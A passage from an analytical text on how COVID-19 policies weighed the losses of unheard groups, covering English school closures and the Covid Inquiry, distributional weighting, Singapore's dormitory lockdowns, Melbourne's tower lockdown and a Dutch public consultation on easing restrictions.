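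None of these changes would give people harmed by emergency policies someone to argue for them when ministers decide. To provide this, Hallett proposed that each government's decision-making groups include a minister responsible for representing vulnerable groups. The UK Government replied that it would ensure the Minister for Women and Equalities was "engaged" in decisions in this area, a weaker commitment than a guaranteed seat. Even with a seat, one minister would have to speak for groups whose interests can conflict. For example, keeping schools closed for longer might protect grandparents but set back the children who live with them.

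## School closures and the costs that were not counted

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced that schools in England would close to most pupils at the end of that week. Scotland and Wales announced closures the same day. COVID-19 seldom made children seriously ill, so the closures were mainly meant to protect adults. Children also could not vote, which makes the closures a good test of whether governments acting quickly consider the losses of people who have no say.

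### One day of planning

Ministers had some warning that schools might have to close. Chris Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 20 October 2025 that SAGE first considered closures on 4 February 2020, six weeks before the decision. Under the existing influenza pandemic plan, closures would have to be prolonged to work, which was a reason to plan early for meals, lessons and child protection. But the Department for Education's priority was to keep schools open. The BBC's *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reports that up to 16 March the department had no contingency plans for closures, and that planning began the day before the decision.

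Some people outside government acted sooner. Jon Coles, a former senior official in the department who runs a large group of schools, said his organisation began telling its schools on 10 or 11 March that closure looked likely. The Independent's *‘Dereliction of duty’ not to plan for Covid school closures* (2025) quotes him calling the department's failure to plan an "extraordinary dereliction of duty". Williamson rejected that description at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 14 October 2025, but accepted that there had been failures in planning.

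The scientific case for closing schools was uncertain. The Cabinet Office told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the earlier consensus had been against closures, and that transmission was a principal reason for the change in March 2020. Russell Viner, a paediatrician not yet involved in SAGE at the time, told the Inquiry on 22 October 2025 that he had sent Whitty a draft review of the research between about 15 and 17 March 2020. The version he and his colleagues published that April covered 16 studies. Evidence from the 2003 SARS outbreak suggested that closing schools had not helped to control it, and recent modelling of COVID-19 predicted that closures alone would prevent only 2% to 4% of deaths.

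That estimate did not settle the question, because ministers had already asked people to work from home and avoid pubs, and a measure that does little by itself can still turn a growing epidemic into a shrinking one when added to others. On 18 March, SAGE advised that the evidence now supported closing schools nationally to prevent intensive care units from running out of capacity. Hallett nevertheless concluded that ministers had limited evidence that closures would curb infections, and that they decided hastily compared with the time they spent considering a London lockdown. The Children's Rights Alliance for England's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing by campaigners who took part in the Inquiry, sets out these findings in detail.

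It is harder to find anyone who spoke for children. Viner knew a lot about their health, but he was reviewing evidence on infection and worked outside the main advisory group. The education secretary was the obvious person to raise their interests in government, but his department had done almost no work on how closures would affect them. Nobody in England formally assessed the effects on children before the schools closed. Michael Gove, then a Cabinet minister, told the Inquiry that the government "did not pay enough attention" to the impact on children, especially vulnerable ones.

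### What children lost

Schools never closed completely. *Corporate Statement of Julia Kinniburgh on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025) describes the measure as closing them "to the majority of pupils". They stayed open to the children of critical workers and to those whom officials classed as vulnerable, such as children with a social worker. The exemption was sensible, but few vulnerable children attended during the first lockdown. It did little for children whose families were afraid to send them or did not know that they could.

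Hallett judged that the danger to these children was foreseeable. Reports from China and Italy already showed large increases in domestic abuse, and a senior police officer called the risk "self-evident". Closing schools also cut children off from teachers who might have noticed that something was wrong. The Children's Rights Alliance for England cites a 31% rise in incidents of death or serious harm to children under one in England between April and September 2020, compared with the same months of 2019. Because babies do not go to school, that figure is better evidence of the effects of isolating families than of closing schools.

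The effect on learning is much easier to measure. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* and estimated that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. Losses were larger in mathematics than in reading, and larger among children from poorer backgrounds.

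Results in England fit this pattern. The government classes pupils as disadvantaged mainly if they have been eligible for income-based free school meals at any time in the previous six years. The share of disadvantaged 11-year-olds who reached the expected standard in reading, writing and mathematics fell from 51% in 2019 to 43% in 2022. Among other pupils, the share fell by about six percentage points from 71%. Relative to each group's 2019 level, the fall was nearly twice as large for disadvantaged pupils.

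These results cannot separate the effects of the closures from those of the rest of the pandemic, including illness, bereavement and months of disrupted attendance. *The Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction During the Pandemic* (2022), by Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues, comes closer, using test scores from 2.1 million pupils in 10,000 American schools. High-poverty schools fell further behind where teaching was remote for longer. Where schools stayed open, pupils still lost some ground, but the gap in mathematics between high-poverty and low-poverty schools did not widen. The comparison is not an experiment, and districts that stayed open differed from others in many ways. It also concerns the 2020–21 school year, when some American pupils were at home for far longer than English ones. Still, a general effect of the pandemic would not easily explain why the gap grew in some places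 and not in others.

Governments could reduce some of these losses without reopening schools. On 20 March 2020, two days after announcing the closures, the UK government promised to pay 80% of the wages of employees who could not work, up to £2,500 a month. It did not agree to fund free school meals over the summer holidays until mid-June, after a campaign by the footballer Marcus Rashford. Hallett called its approach to holiday meals a "blunder". The wage scheme was far more expensive and complicated, so cost and difficulty do not explain why it came first. Businesses and unions could put their case to the Treasury in March, but children who needed meals had to rely on Rashford's campaign months later.

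### Impact assessments that came late or not at all

An impact assessment is a written estimate of a decision's effects on named groups, made before the decision or soon after it. British ministers already had a legal reason to prepare them, because the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality between groups defined by characteristics such as sex, race and disability. Johnson told the Inquiry that he neither received nor considered any equality impact assessments when making fundamental decisions about imposing or easing restrictions. Officials had prepared an equality analysis of the Coronavirus Act, the main emergency law of March 2020, but Hallett found that it was "drafted at a high level" and did not examine closing schools in detail.

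Better compliance with the duty would still have left a large gap, because the duty does not cover income. It does cover age, but the Equality Act makes an exception for decisions about the education of pupils in schools. Officials could therefore have met the duty in full without considering how closures would affect children because of their age or poverty. They would at least have had to consider disabled pupils, who often lost therapy and care when they lost school.

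A child rights impact assessment fills much of this gap because its author must work out how a decision will affect children and what might reduce the harm. None of the UK's four governments carried out a detailed assessment of any kind before closing schools or imposing the first lockdown. The Welsh government produced some assessments two months into lockdown, which Hallett considered too late. According to the Inquiry's summary, which appears in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), governments generally applied the tools they had after making the decisions.

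There is some evidence that assessments can change policy. According to Hallett, their use in Wales led the government to add visits to care homes and hospices to the list of acceptable reasons for meeting indoors. This was a small change to a large set of rules, but assessments are best suited to changes of this kind, in which ministers keep a restriction and remove a harmful part that adds little to its effect.

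Hallett's other example is weaker. In 2020 Wales exempted children under 11 from social distancing, and Scotland exempted children under 12 from the "rule of six", which limited the size of gatherings. England included young children in its rule for "clarity and simplicity". Hallett thought an assessment of children's rights might have focused more attention on their interests. But SAGE and some ministers were already pressing for an exemption, and the most senior people in government knew about the problem when they refused it. An assessment might have embarrassed them into giving a better reason if they had been obliged to publish the assessment.

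### How a total can hide the losers

The usual way to compare a policy's good and bad effects is a cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a money value on each effect and the policy passes if the total benefits exceed the total costs. The UK government never did this for lockdown as a whole. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told the Inquiry it was "true" that nobody had completed a full cost-benefit analysis. Hallett notes that the government also did not build a single model combining economic, epidemiological and health effects. Lombardelli, at the Treasury, thought such a model was unworkable, but Hallett concluded from other evidence that it was possible and worth attempting.

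Such a model could have helped ministers and still hidden the losses of poor families, because a cost-benefit analysis counts £100 the same whoever gains or loses it. The analysis does not require the winners to compensate the losers. The standard defence is that they could do so and still come out ahead if the total is positive.

One remedy is distributional weighting, which counts a given money loss as larger when it falls on a poorer person. The usual formula for the weight, *w*, is:

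*w* = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable as people get richer. If η is 0, everyone's pounds count equally, and if it is 1, a pound counts double for someone on half the average income. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising policies, put η at 1.3. At that value, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the average income, and about 0.4 times as much for someone on double the average.

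In a hypothetical country with an average income of £40,000, the government closes some workplaces for a month. A million people who earn £80,000 can work from home, and the lower risk of infection is worth £300 to each of them. A million people who earn £20,000 lose wages, and each is £200 worse off even after counting their own health benefits.

| Invented example | Better-paid group | Lower-paid group | Net result |
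|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | £80,000 | £20,000 | |
| Gain or loss per person | +£300 | −£200 | |
| Unweighted total | +£300m | −£200m | **+£100m** |
| Weight (η = 1.3) | 0.406 | 2.462 | |
| Weighted total | +£122m | −£492m | **−£370m** |

The measure passes without weights but fails badly with them. The exact value of η hardly matters, because the result turns negative once η exceeds about 0.3. Compensation matters much more. If the government taxed each better-paid person £220 and gave the money to the lower-paid group, each better-paid person would still be £80 better off and each lower-paid person would be £20 better off, so the measure would pass whatever the weights.

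Many economists object to weighting for this reason. They prefer to choose the policy with the largest total benefit and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which can do it more cheaply. That is sensible when the compensation arrives, but in an emergency it may come late, as it did with holiday meals, or never. Money also cannot easily make up for the year of reading lessons a seven-year-old missed.

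Distributional weights would have been useless in March 2020 without an estimate of what different families stood to lose. They are also hard to apply to children, who have no income. Analysts can use the parents' income instead, but much of the damage from lost schooling comes as lower earnings decades later, and cost-benefit analysis counts distant losses for less. At the Green Book's standard rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 of earnings lost in 30 years' time counts as about £356 today. Ministers would have learned more in the first week from a simple list of who would lose what, with a rough size for each loss, than from a sophisticated total.

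Weighting does not necessarily count against restrictions. If low-paid workers are more likely to catch the virus, they gain more health from a measure that suppresses it, and weighting counts both those gains and their lost wages more heavily. The balance depends on who was in danger, and much of the argument over lockdowns is about that same question.

### Did people who could work from home shift the costs?

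In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), which is mostly about the United States, Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that the officials, academics and journalists who supported long restrictions were mostly people who could do their jobs from a laptop. Others kept delivering food and staffing warehouses, or lost their work, while poor children fell behind at school. Macedo and Lee point out that, in documents from before the pandemic, planners had expressed doubt that many of these measures would work and had warned about their costs. They also compare American states and find that those with stricter policies did not have lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived.

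Remarks by Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health in 2020, support their complaint about what experts counted. He said in 2023 that public health officials had tended to "attach infinite value to stopping the disease" and none to the disruption of people's lives. Officials who give a loss no value also fail to count how unequally it falls.

Public health research gives several reasons to doubt the larger conclusion. People who could not work from home were also the most exposed to the virus. The Office for National Statistics found that men in elementary occupations, which include cleaners and security guards, had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates in England and Wales in 2020. Restrictions that lowered infections across the population therefore protected these workers too, perhaps more than they protected professionals, who could have stayed at home anyway. Even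 without orders to close, some low-paid workers would have lost income because people chose to be cautious.

The main factual dispute is whether restrictions lowered infections. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that strict social distancing had substantially reduced transmission. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compared all 50 US states and found that states that made more use of mandates had lower infection rates. But lower death rates were most clearly associated with vaccination, and restaurant closures were associated with lower employment.

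Comparisons between states are weak evidence for or against strict policies. Places that the virus hit early, such as New York, had many deaths before they could act and then imposed strict rules in response, which makes strict policies look less effective than they were. But people in states that kept strict rules for longer were often more cautious anyway, which makes the policies look more effective. Adjusting for differences between states can reduce both problems but not remove them.

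The claim about who bore the costs is stronger than the claim that restrictions failed, and it doesn't depend on restrictions having failed. Hallett thought the UK should have locked down earlier, so she disagrees with Macedo and Lee about the most important decision of the pandemic. Yet she too blamed a lack of diversity among decision-makers for policy discussions that overlooked "those who lived in tower blocks and had no garden", and parents who could not afford laptops for their children. Someone can believe that closing schools saved lives and that the people who closed them had little idea what it would be like for many families.

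Saying that professionals *shifted* costs onto others suggests something closer to intent, and there is little evidence of that in Britain. Ministers and officials also had children at home. The decisions of March 2020 seem to have come much more from ignorance and haste, which better information could partly correct.

### Would more counting have meant more delay?

The best reason to doubt the concern for hidden costs is that the UK government acted too late. Hallett reported modelling suggesting that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, a reduction of 48%, if lockdown had started a week earlier. That is an average of more than 3,000 deaths for each day of delay. If ministers had paused for even two days to commission an assessment of children's rights, they might have caused more harm than the assessment could have prevented.

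The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* explains that the figure comes from 2021 modelling, which covers only deaths up to 1 July 2020. The modelling is of the whole lockdown, so it does not show how many lives closing schools earlier would have saved on its own. But the general point that delay is dangerous is right.

In this case, however, ministers did not save any time by leaving out the assessment. SAGE first discussed school closures 43 days before the announcement on 18 March, and one official could have drafted a useful assessment in a fraction of that time. The government acted late and without knowing the consequences because it had not planned for a measure it hoped to avoid.

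An assessment was still needed after schools closed. According to Kinniburgh's statement, schools first partially reopened on 1 June 2020 and fully reopened that autumn. Officials could have spent the first week on laptops, meals and home visits to vulnerable children, and then studied the wider effects while the schools were shut. Hallett accepted that many decision-makers might have felt there was no time for formal assessments at the start, but she thought they should have commissioned them earlier, or "at least as soon as circumstances permitted". Ministers had nine months to do so before schools closed to most pupils again in January 2021.

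A more troubling version of the objection is that ministers who are reluctant to act may use a list of costs as an excuse to wait, even when they have plenty of time to read it. The Treasury's one-sided briefing against a circuit breaker in September 2020 came close to this. The education magazine Tes reported that Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, later said earlier action that September might have avoided the need to close schools in January. Hancock had argued for tougher measures, so his later judgment reflects well on him, and a more infectious variant also drove up cases that winter. Still, it is quite possible that a delay meant to limit economic losses made the losses to children worse.

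An assessment should describe the effects of both waiting and acting, for the same groups and over the same period. If ministers had seen an estimate in September 2020 of how many weeks of school children might miss because of a winter surge, concern for children could have been a reason to act sooner.

### The proposed duties and the government's answer

Hallett wanted the UK government to make child rights impact assessments a legal requirement in England. In its March 2026 response, the government agreed that children's rights matter in policymaking but declined to legislate "at this time". It argued that compulsory assessments might become a "mechanical recitation of points" and would not necessarily improve outcomes. It also quoted Hallett's remark about insufficient time but left out the criticism that followed. The Department for Education will continue to promote voluntary assessments.

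The worry about box-ticking is fair. The equality analysis of the Coronavirus Act shows that officials can prepare a document and still miss the most important effects. But 2020 provides stronger evidence against the voluntary approach, because child rights impact assessments already existed and nobody in England used one before closing schools. A legal duty could avoid some of the drawbacks of both approaches if it allowed ministers to act first, then required them to publish an assessment within a few weeks and say what they would change in response. Even a poor assessment would give campaigners and members of parliament something to criticise.

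The government was more receptive to the socio-economic duty. This part of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies making strategic decisions to consider how they could reduce inequalities that result from social and economic disadvantage. Parliament passed it, but no government has brought it into force in England. The UK Government now says it is working towards doing so and is drafting guidance. The existing equality rules omit income, which the duty would address.

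Scotland's experience is a reason to expect only modest results from such a duty. Its version had been in force since 2018, yet the Scottish government also closed schools without a detailed impact assessment. Hallett found that none of the four governments had systematically considered how its decisions would affect vulnerable people. A duty to consider something has little effect in a crisis if nobody has prepared the information in advance or been given the job of insisting on it.

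Hallett's proposed framework comes closest to meeting that need. Before the next pandemic, each government would identify the people most at risk from the disease and those most likely to suffer from the response, and set out specific steps to protect both groups. The framework would include equality impact assessments, and governments that had to suspend them in a crisis would resume them as soon as possible. Because officials would have done most of the thinking before an emergency began, this remedy suits fast decisions better than an assessment written from scratch.

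The government agreed with the aim and pointed to existing work. It had issued internal guidance on identifying groups that an emergency might disproportionately affect, and built a tool to estimate how many people are vulnerable to particular risks. The health department will review existing guidance and consult people with "lived experience" of being at risk. Hallett had also asked each government to publish who would be responsible for making sure these people were considered throughout a crisis, but the UK government did not name anyone in its response to that recommendation.

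## Migrant workers in Singapore and tower residents in Melbourne

Singapore confined migrant workers to their dormitories in April 2020. Unlike the parents of most children shut out of English schools, these workers could not vote in the country where they lived. Singapore held a general election that July, before officials had finished clearing the dormitories of infection. In the same month, the Australian state of Victoria confined about 3,000 people to nine public housing towers in Melbourne without warning.

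A group can go unheard in three ways. It may have no channel for telling decision-makers what its members know or need. Decision-makers may ignore the channel it has. Or they may receive the information but not treat the group's losses as a reason to act differently. This last failure is hard to detect from outside, because officials who considered a loss and accepted it may make the same decision as officials who did not care. These failures need different remedies. A new advisory committee would help people who have no channel, but not people whose complaints officials have already read and dismissed.

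### Warnings about the dormitories

About 323,000 migrant workers lived in Singapore's 43 purpose-built dormitories, according to *Risk Communication and Community Engagement During the Migrant Worker COVID-19 Outbreak*. Each dormitory housed up to 25,000 people, with six to 32 sharing a unit. The residents were men, mainly from Bangladesh, India and China, who worked in industries such as construction and cleaning. They were excluded from the country's universal health coverage and had no legal right to rest days.

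The first dormitory case came on 8 February 2020. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that activists were already complaining that month about crowded and often unsanitary dormitories. On 23 March, The Straits Times printed *Employers' practices leave foreign workers vulnerable to infection* (2020), a letter in which the migrant workers' charity Transient Workers Count Too warned that a cluster could break out in a dormitory. The charity wrote that employers housed 12 to 20 men together and that there was probably too little spare accommodation to isolate people.

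The charity, Transient Workers Count Too, also wrote that some employers imposed fines worth several times a worker's daily pay. It returned to the fines in *Transmission at worksites* (2020), suggesting that men with mild symptoms may not have wanted to see a doctor or take a day off. This information was useful for controlling the disease, because a system that relies on people reporting their symptoms will miss those who cannot afford to report them.

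Officials found the first dormitory cluster at the end of March. The manpower ministry had already advised dormitories on precautions, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Additional Measures to Minimise Further Spread of COVID-19 Within Foreign Worker Dormitories* (2020), but cases kept rising. On 5 April the government locked down two dormitories. Within three days the virus had reached at least nine more, and by the end of the month the government had locked down all dormitories.

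The charity Transient Workers Count Too objected in *Quarantine and testing* that men in such crowded rooms could not keep their distance, so confining a whole dormitory could sharply increase infections inside it. It pointed to a ship on which the virus had kept spreading while passengers stayed in their rooms. The government's experience later supported part of this argument. Officials halved the density of the dormitories by moving workers elsewhere, but this was not enough, and they also had to identify infected people quickly and move them out.

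### Infections and the official review

Between March and August 2020, Singapore confirmed more than 50,000 COVID-19 cases in the dormitories and about 2,000 in a general population of over five million, according to *Decreased dengue transmission in migrant worker populations in Singapore*. That is roughly one dormitory resident in six, compared with one person in 2,500 elsewhere. In 2020 as a whole, dormitory residents made up 93% of the country's confirmed cases, according to *Burden of chronic diseases in migrant workers (MW) in Singapore*.

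Using blood tests for past infection, officials found that nearly half of about 300,000 dormitory residents had caught the virus by the end of 2020, almost three times the number of confirmed cases. Officials also tested dormitory residents more thoroughly than other people, so confirmed cases probably exaggerate the gap in infection rates between the two groups. But the gap would still be large even if infections outside the dormitories were ten times the confirmed number, because that would be only about 0.4% of the population.

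The serology figure comes from the *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), published by the Prime Minister's Office, in which the government conceded that early precautions in the dormitories had been insufficient. It said it should have "probed deeper", for instance by testing samples of residents. It had not known which block each worker lived in, because dormitory operators held that information. It also had no combined record of workers who had sought treatment for respiratory symptoms, some of whom had gone to charities, and so missed an early sign of the outbreak.

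The review defended the initial response as consistent with what officials knew. They had followed procedures from the 2003 SARS outbreak and believed that people without symptoms could not spread the virus. They felt they could not justify restricting workers' movements without clearer evidence. The review also noted that only two dormitory residents had died, and described teams that delivered meals and checked that workers were still being paid.

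In another defence, reported in *Coronavirus* (Tan Tam Mei, 2020), Speaker of Parliament and former manpower minister Tan Chuan-Jin argued that bad living conditions alone did not explain the outbreak, and that a highly contagious virus among people living in close quarters was a more likely cause. That may be right, but the charity had also warned about close quarters, and better kitchens or cleaner toilets would not have fixed the crowding of 20 men in a room.

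The government was less sure of its decision to keep restricting workers' movements long after the outbreak. It had feared reinfection, but accepted in the review that it could have eased some rules earlier, especially once most workers had been vaccinated and boosted, and that the restrictions had harmed workers' mental health. The opposition politician Perera pointed out in *On the Covid White Paper* that the last movement restrictions did not end until 1 March 2023. He added that workers had stayed under tight rules while other people moved freely, even though the workers' vaccination rate was higher than average.

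The White Paper drew on interviews with ministers and civil servants and on views from business and community groups. Its chapter on the dormitories thanks charities for providing meals but does not mention that some of them had warned of an outbreak.

### An afternoon's notice in Melbourne

Victoria's health department was both the landlord of the nine Melbourne towers and the agency in charge of the outbreak response. By its figures, known cases in the towers rose from two on 24 June 2020 to 17 on 1 July and 34 on 4 July. The worst-affected tower, 33 Alfred Street, had no balconies and 484 registered residents, almost 45% of them children. The state's Deputy Chief Health Officer was "quite terrified" that there would be hundreds of cases within a week.

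The fullest account of what followed is the Victorian Ombudsman's *Investigation into the detention and treatment of public housing residents* (2020). At 11am on Saturday 4 July, officials met to plan a quarantine. Senior health officials left expecting it to begin about 36 hours later, although the Emergency Management Commissioner recalled always expecting it to start that day. A cabinet committee met at 1.45pm, and soon afterwards the Deputy Chief Health Officer learned that the quarantine would start that afternoon.

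Lawyers emailed her the detention orders and a 15-page human rights assessment at 3.46pm, while she was on her way to the press conference. She had less than 15 minutes to consider them before signing. At 4.08pm the premier announced a lockdown "effective immediately", and hundreds of police officers surrounded the towers. People living across the road from 33 Alfred Street had nearly eight hours to prepare for much milder restrictions.

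Many residents learned of the lockdown from the police. There were no qualified interpreters at the towers on the first evening. Some households did not receive the English document setting out the terms of their detention until the third day, and a translated explanation arrived on the fifth or sixth. The lockdown ended on the sixth day for eight of the towers but lasted another nine days at 33 Alfred Street.

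Officials also had no plan for getting food or medicine to 3,000 people. On the second day, a man whom the Ombudsman calls Khaled phoned the department's hotline to say his household of nine did not have enough food for the evening. He also asked for masks and paracetamol because some of them had the virus. The department took more than 48 hours to assign his request to anyone. Another caller's mother and elderly grandmother waited about a week for arthritis, blood pressure and diabetes medicines.

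Emergency care worked better, and ambulances promptly took several residents to hospital. Volunteers and community organisations filled many of the other gaps. But residents of 33 Alfred Street had no outdoor exercise for the first week. When it began, police escorted them to a fenced area that some compared to a cage. The department quickly removed the fencing, which it called a misunderstanding.

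### The Ombudsman and the government

Deborah Glass, the Ombudsman, accepted that temporarily detaining residents may have been an appropriate way to contain the outbreak. She objected mainly to detaining them immediately, without preparation or specific health advice that it had to happen that day. She concluded that the detention at 33 Alfred Street appeared to breach Victoria's human rights law, and recommended that the government apologise for the harm caused by the lack of notice.

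The department rejected Glass's legal conclusions, replying that "perfection can be the enemy of the good" and that acting so quickly may have saved lives. The Journal reported that the housing minister, Richard Wynne, said, "We make no apology for saving people's lives." This did not answer Glass's criticism, because she had not asked him to apologise for stopping the outbreak.

Two residents sued the state over the lockdown in March 2021 (Supreme Court of Victoria, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2023). The state agreed to pay A$5 million without apologising or admitting wrongdoing, and its lawyers maintained that the lockdown had been justifiable (Croft, *'Heartbreaking' $5m public housing settlement comes without apology from Victorian government*, 2023). Each adult would receive A$2,200 and each child A$1,130 (SBS, *Melbourne COVID tower lockdown residents paid out, government remains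 defiant*). A judge approved the settlement in August 2023 but noted that it was towards the "lower end" (Matthews, *Court approves 'lower end' settlement in public housing class action*, 2023). Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the lockdown was lawful.

### Why decision-makers did not hear them

Singapore's government had no adequate way to get some of the most useful information. A charity's clinic might see a rise in coughs and fevers, but nobody combined its records with those of other clinics. The migrant workers also had no vote they could use to press for a better way to get this information to the government.

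Other information was in the newspaper. Officials most likely ignored the channels that carried the February complaints and the March letter, though they may have read the warnings and given them no weight. Uncertainty about the virus does not fully excuse their inaction, because the charity had identified problems they could have worked on without confining anyone, such as the fines and the shortage of spare rooms.

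The government gave too little weight to the workers' freedom when it kept restrictions in place after vaccination. Officials knew that the workers had protection against the virus and still lived under tighter rules than everyone else. They did consider the workers' interests, since reinfection would have harmed the workers too, but the government later said it had been too slow to restore their freedom.

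Melbourne is a clearer case of officials ignoring a channel for consulting residents. On 3 July they were planning to involve local health providers and community leaders in a testing campaign, but nobody consulted those leaders before the lockdown the next day. The Deputy Chief Health Officer told the Victorian Ombudsman that she would have preferred to consult them and that one more day would have made it possible.

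The law also let residents complain to the head of the health department, but the information they received did not mention this. The department head received no complaints about 33 Alfred Street, while the Ombudsman received more than 85 about the towers. A government that relied only on its own formal complaints channel would have missed the residents' dissatisfaction.

It is unclear whether ministers gave any weight to the residents' losses, because the government refused to give the Ombudsman the cabinet papers. The human rights assessment acknowledged that the lockdown would restrict residents' rights but did not meaningfully consider less restrictive options, such as starting later. Some of the information that reached decision-makers was wrong. Documents about the lockdown included security concerns that residents could have corrected if anyone had asked them, and that Glass thought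 rested partly on stereotypes about people in public housing.

On 7 July, three days into the lockdown, officials set up daily meetings between the health department, police and representatives of more than 20 community associations. Glass found that the group identified and resolved problems effectively. Some community representatives also joined the team managing the response on site. But meeting community leaders is not the same as meeting residents, and one resident asked officials to "stop making meetings about us without us".

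### Would consultation have controlled the virus better?

The Melbourne lockdown seems to have controlled the virus without prior consultation. The growth rate of cases in the towers peaked at about 40% on 5 July and fell to 4% after 11 July, a quarter of the state average. Mass testing probably exaggerated the improvement by finding many existing infections in the first few days, but Glass agreed that the lockdown had worked.

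Waiting to consult could have led to more infections. Known cases had doubled in three days, and if infections had kept growing at that rate, a delay until midnight on 5 July would have increased them by about a third. That estimate is probably too high, because ordinary stay-at-home rules were due to begin on the night of 4 July. The Deputy Chief Health Officer doubted that one day would have made a "hugely significant difference", but later added that it would probably have meant a few more infections, which could have spread further. A planning document also recorded a concern that residents would leave if they saw the operation coming.

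Even without a day for consultation, officials could have telephoned a few community leaders between the 11am meeting and the 4pm announcement to ask which languages residents spoke and who needed medicine. The calls would not have produced a complete plan, but they might have got interpreters to the towers that evening. They would probably have helped residents' general health more than infection control, since a week without diabetes medication is dangerous whether or not someone has COVID-19.

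A later testing effort at Melbourne's Carlton estates offers some evidence that earlier engagement helps. Officials involved and trained local leaders from the start, and one community advocate told the Ombudsman that it was "a relief" not to see the earlier experience repeated. But this is one person's judgement of how residents fared, and it does not show that early engagement reduced infections.

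The case that listening would have improved disease control is stronger in Singapore, because the charity knew things that affected how the virus would spread. But the March letter came only about a week before the first dormitory cluster, which left too little time to find rooms for tens of thousands of people. Tests were also scarce, and laboratories initially needed at least 12 hours to process each one. Acting on the complaints in February would have given officials more time to find spare rooms and stop employers from punishing sick workers.

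One employer, the construction company Woh Hup, began preparing early, in late January, according to The Straits Times' *Rethinking dorms* (2020). It ran four dormitories for 2,000 workers and had another 1,700 staying elsewhere. By 27 April, 12 of its workers had tested positive, or about 0.3%. By 6 May, more than 5% of dormitory workers nationally had confirmed infections, based on the case count in *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations*. This is only weak evidence that Woh Hup's precautions worked, because the dates differ, testing was still limited and the company declined to give later figures. It is also evidence for preparing early, which a company can do without consulting its workers.

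Even with consultation, the interests of people inside a locked building would have conflicted with those of people outside. Confining a dormitory can protect the rest of a city while exposing healthy residents to infected roommates. If residents had been able to negotiate, they might have accepted confinement in exchange for rapid testing, separate rooms for the sick and a date for reviewing the restrictions. Singapore eventually provided the testing and separate rooms, but its migrant workers waited almost three years for all the restrictions on their movement to end.

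## Asking the public how to leave lockdown in the Netherlands

Officials in Melbourne had about five hours between planning the tower lockdown and announcing it, too little time to consult 3,000 people. Governments usually have longer to decide how to lift restrictions, because they know the decision is coming. In the first week of April 2020, Dutch policymakers told researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) that they expected to decide in May how to relax the national lockdown. The researchers used the time to ask the public, and about 30,000 people answered.

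In *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) used a method called participatory value evaluation, in which many people choose online among policy options under the same constraint that the government faces. Choosing one measure can therefore leave no room for another, whereas a respondent to an ordinary poll can support every popular measure at once.

The researchers thought a citizens' assembly would take too long. In an American project, citizens discussed measures against pandemic influenza. The project held its meetings within a month, but took eight months from planning to final report.

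### Twenty days to build it

Design began on 9 April with an online brainstorm, in which staff from the national public health institute, the health ministry and the finance ministry listed the relaxations they were considering and the effects they expected. The researchers then asked academics what was missing from the list, and asked epidemiologists for the rough size of each effect. Prompted by the academics, the researchers added the option of lifting all restrictions in three northern provinces with few infections, and showed deaths above and below the age of 70 separately. After testing a draft on 80 people, they opened the website on 29 April.

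The researchers collected two samples. For the first, the polling company Kantar Public invited members of its online panel, chosen to match the adult population by age and gender, and 3,358 of them finished. The second was an open version that anyone else could use, and 26,293 people did. TU Delft (2020) had expected about 10,000 participants, but according to TU Delft's *Involving the public in policy quandaries*, 18,000 took part in the first two days. The server failed for five hours on the second day. The researchers stopped collecting answers on 4 May, sent draft results to the health ministry and the public health institute that day, and delivered final results on 6 May, 27 days after the brainstorm.

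### One participant's choice

Suppose a participant called Anna opens the website. She is invented, but the figures she sees are among those the researchers used. For each of eight options, she sees the percentage by which it would increase the pressure on health care, along with five other effects: extra deaths among people under 70, extra deaths among people over 70, extra lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries avoided, and households spared a long-term loss of at least 15% of their income.

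Anna starts with "contact professions", meaning jobs such as hairdressing and physiotherapy. Reopening them would add 10% to the pressure on health care and cause 700 extra deaths, but spare 50,000 households a long-term loss of income. She selects this option and then the reopening of most other businesses, which adds another 10% and another 700 deaths. Her total is 20%, and hospitals can handle up to 25%, according to the website.

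She would also like nursing homes to allow visitors. Allowing visitors adds 20% and 2,100 deaths, nearly all of them among people over 70, but prevents lasting mental injury to 30,000 people. At 40%, the website warns her that health care would be overstretched. Reopening restaurants and entertainment would take her to 60%, but the website does not accept totals above 50%.

Anna drops restaurants. She then decides that adding 40% to the pressure on health care is too risky, and replaces nursing home visits with contact between close relatives from different households, which adds only 10%. Her final advice adds 30% and, by the website's figures, causes 2,900 extra deaths. She could also have advised the government to relax nothing. She explains her choices in writing, names the options she thinks the government should rule out, and answers questions about herself, including how much each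 relaxation she recommended would affect her own life.

### From choices to values

The researchers prepared 60 versions, so other participants saw different numbers. Reopening contact professions caused 200 extra deaths among people over 70 in some versions and 400, 600 or 1,000 in others. If people who saw 200 deaths chose the option much more often than people who saw 1,000, then deaths must have mattered a great deal to participants.

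To measure how much, the researchers assumed that each person picks the combination they value most within the 50% limit, and that people also value leaving some health care capacity unused. The value of an option *j* to one person is:

*V*ⱼ = exp(δⱼ + Σₖ βₖ*x*ⱼₖ + εⱼ)

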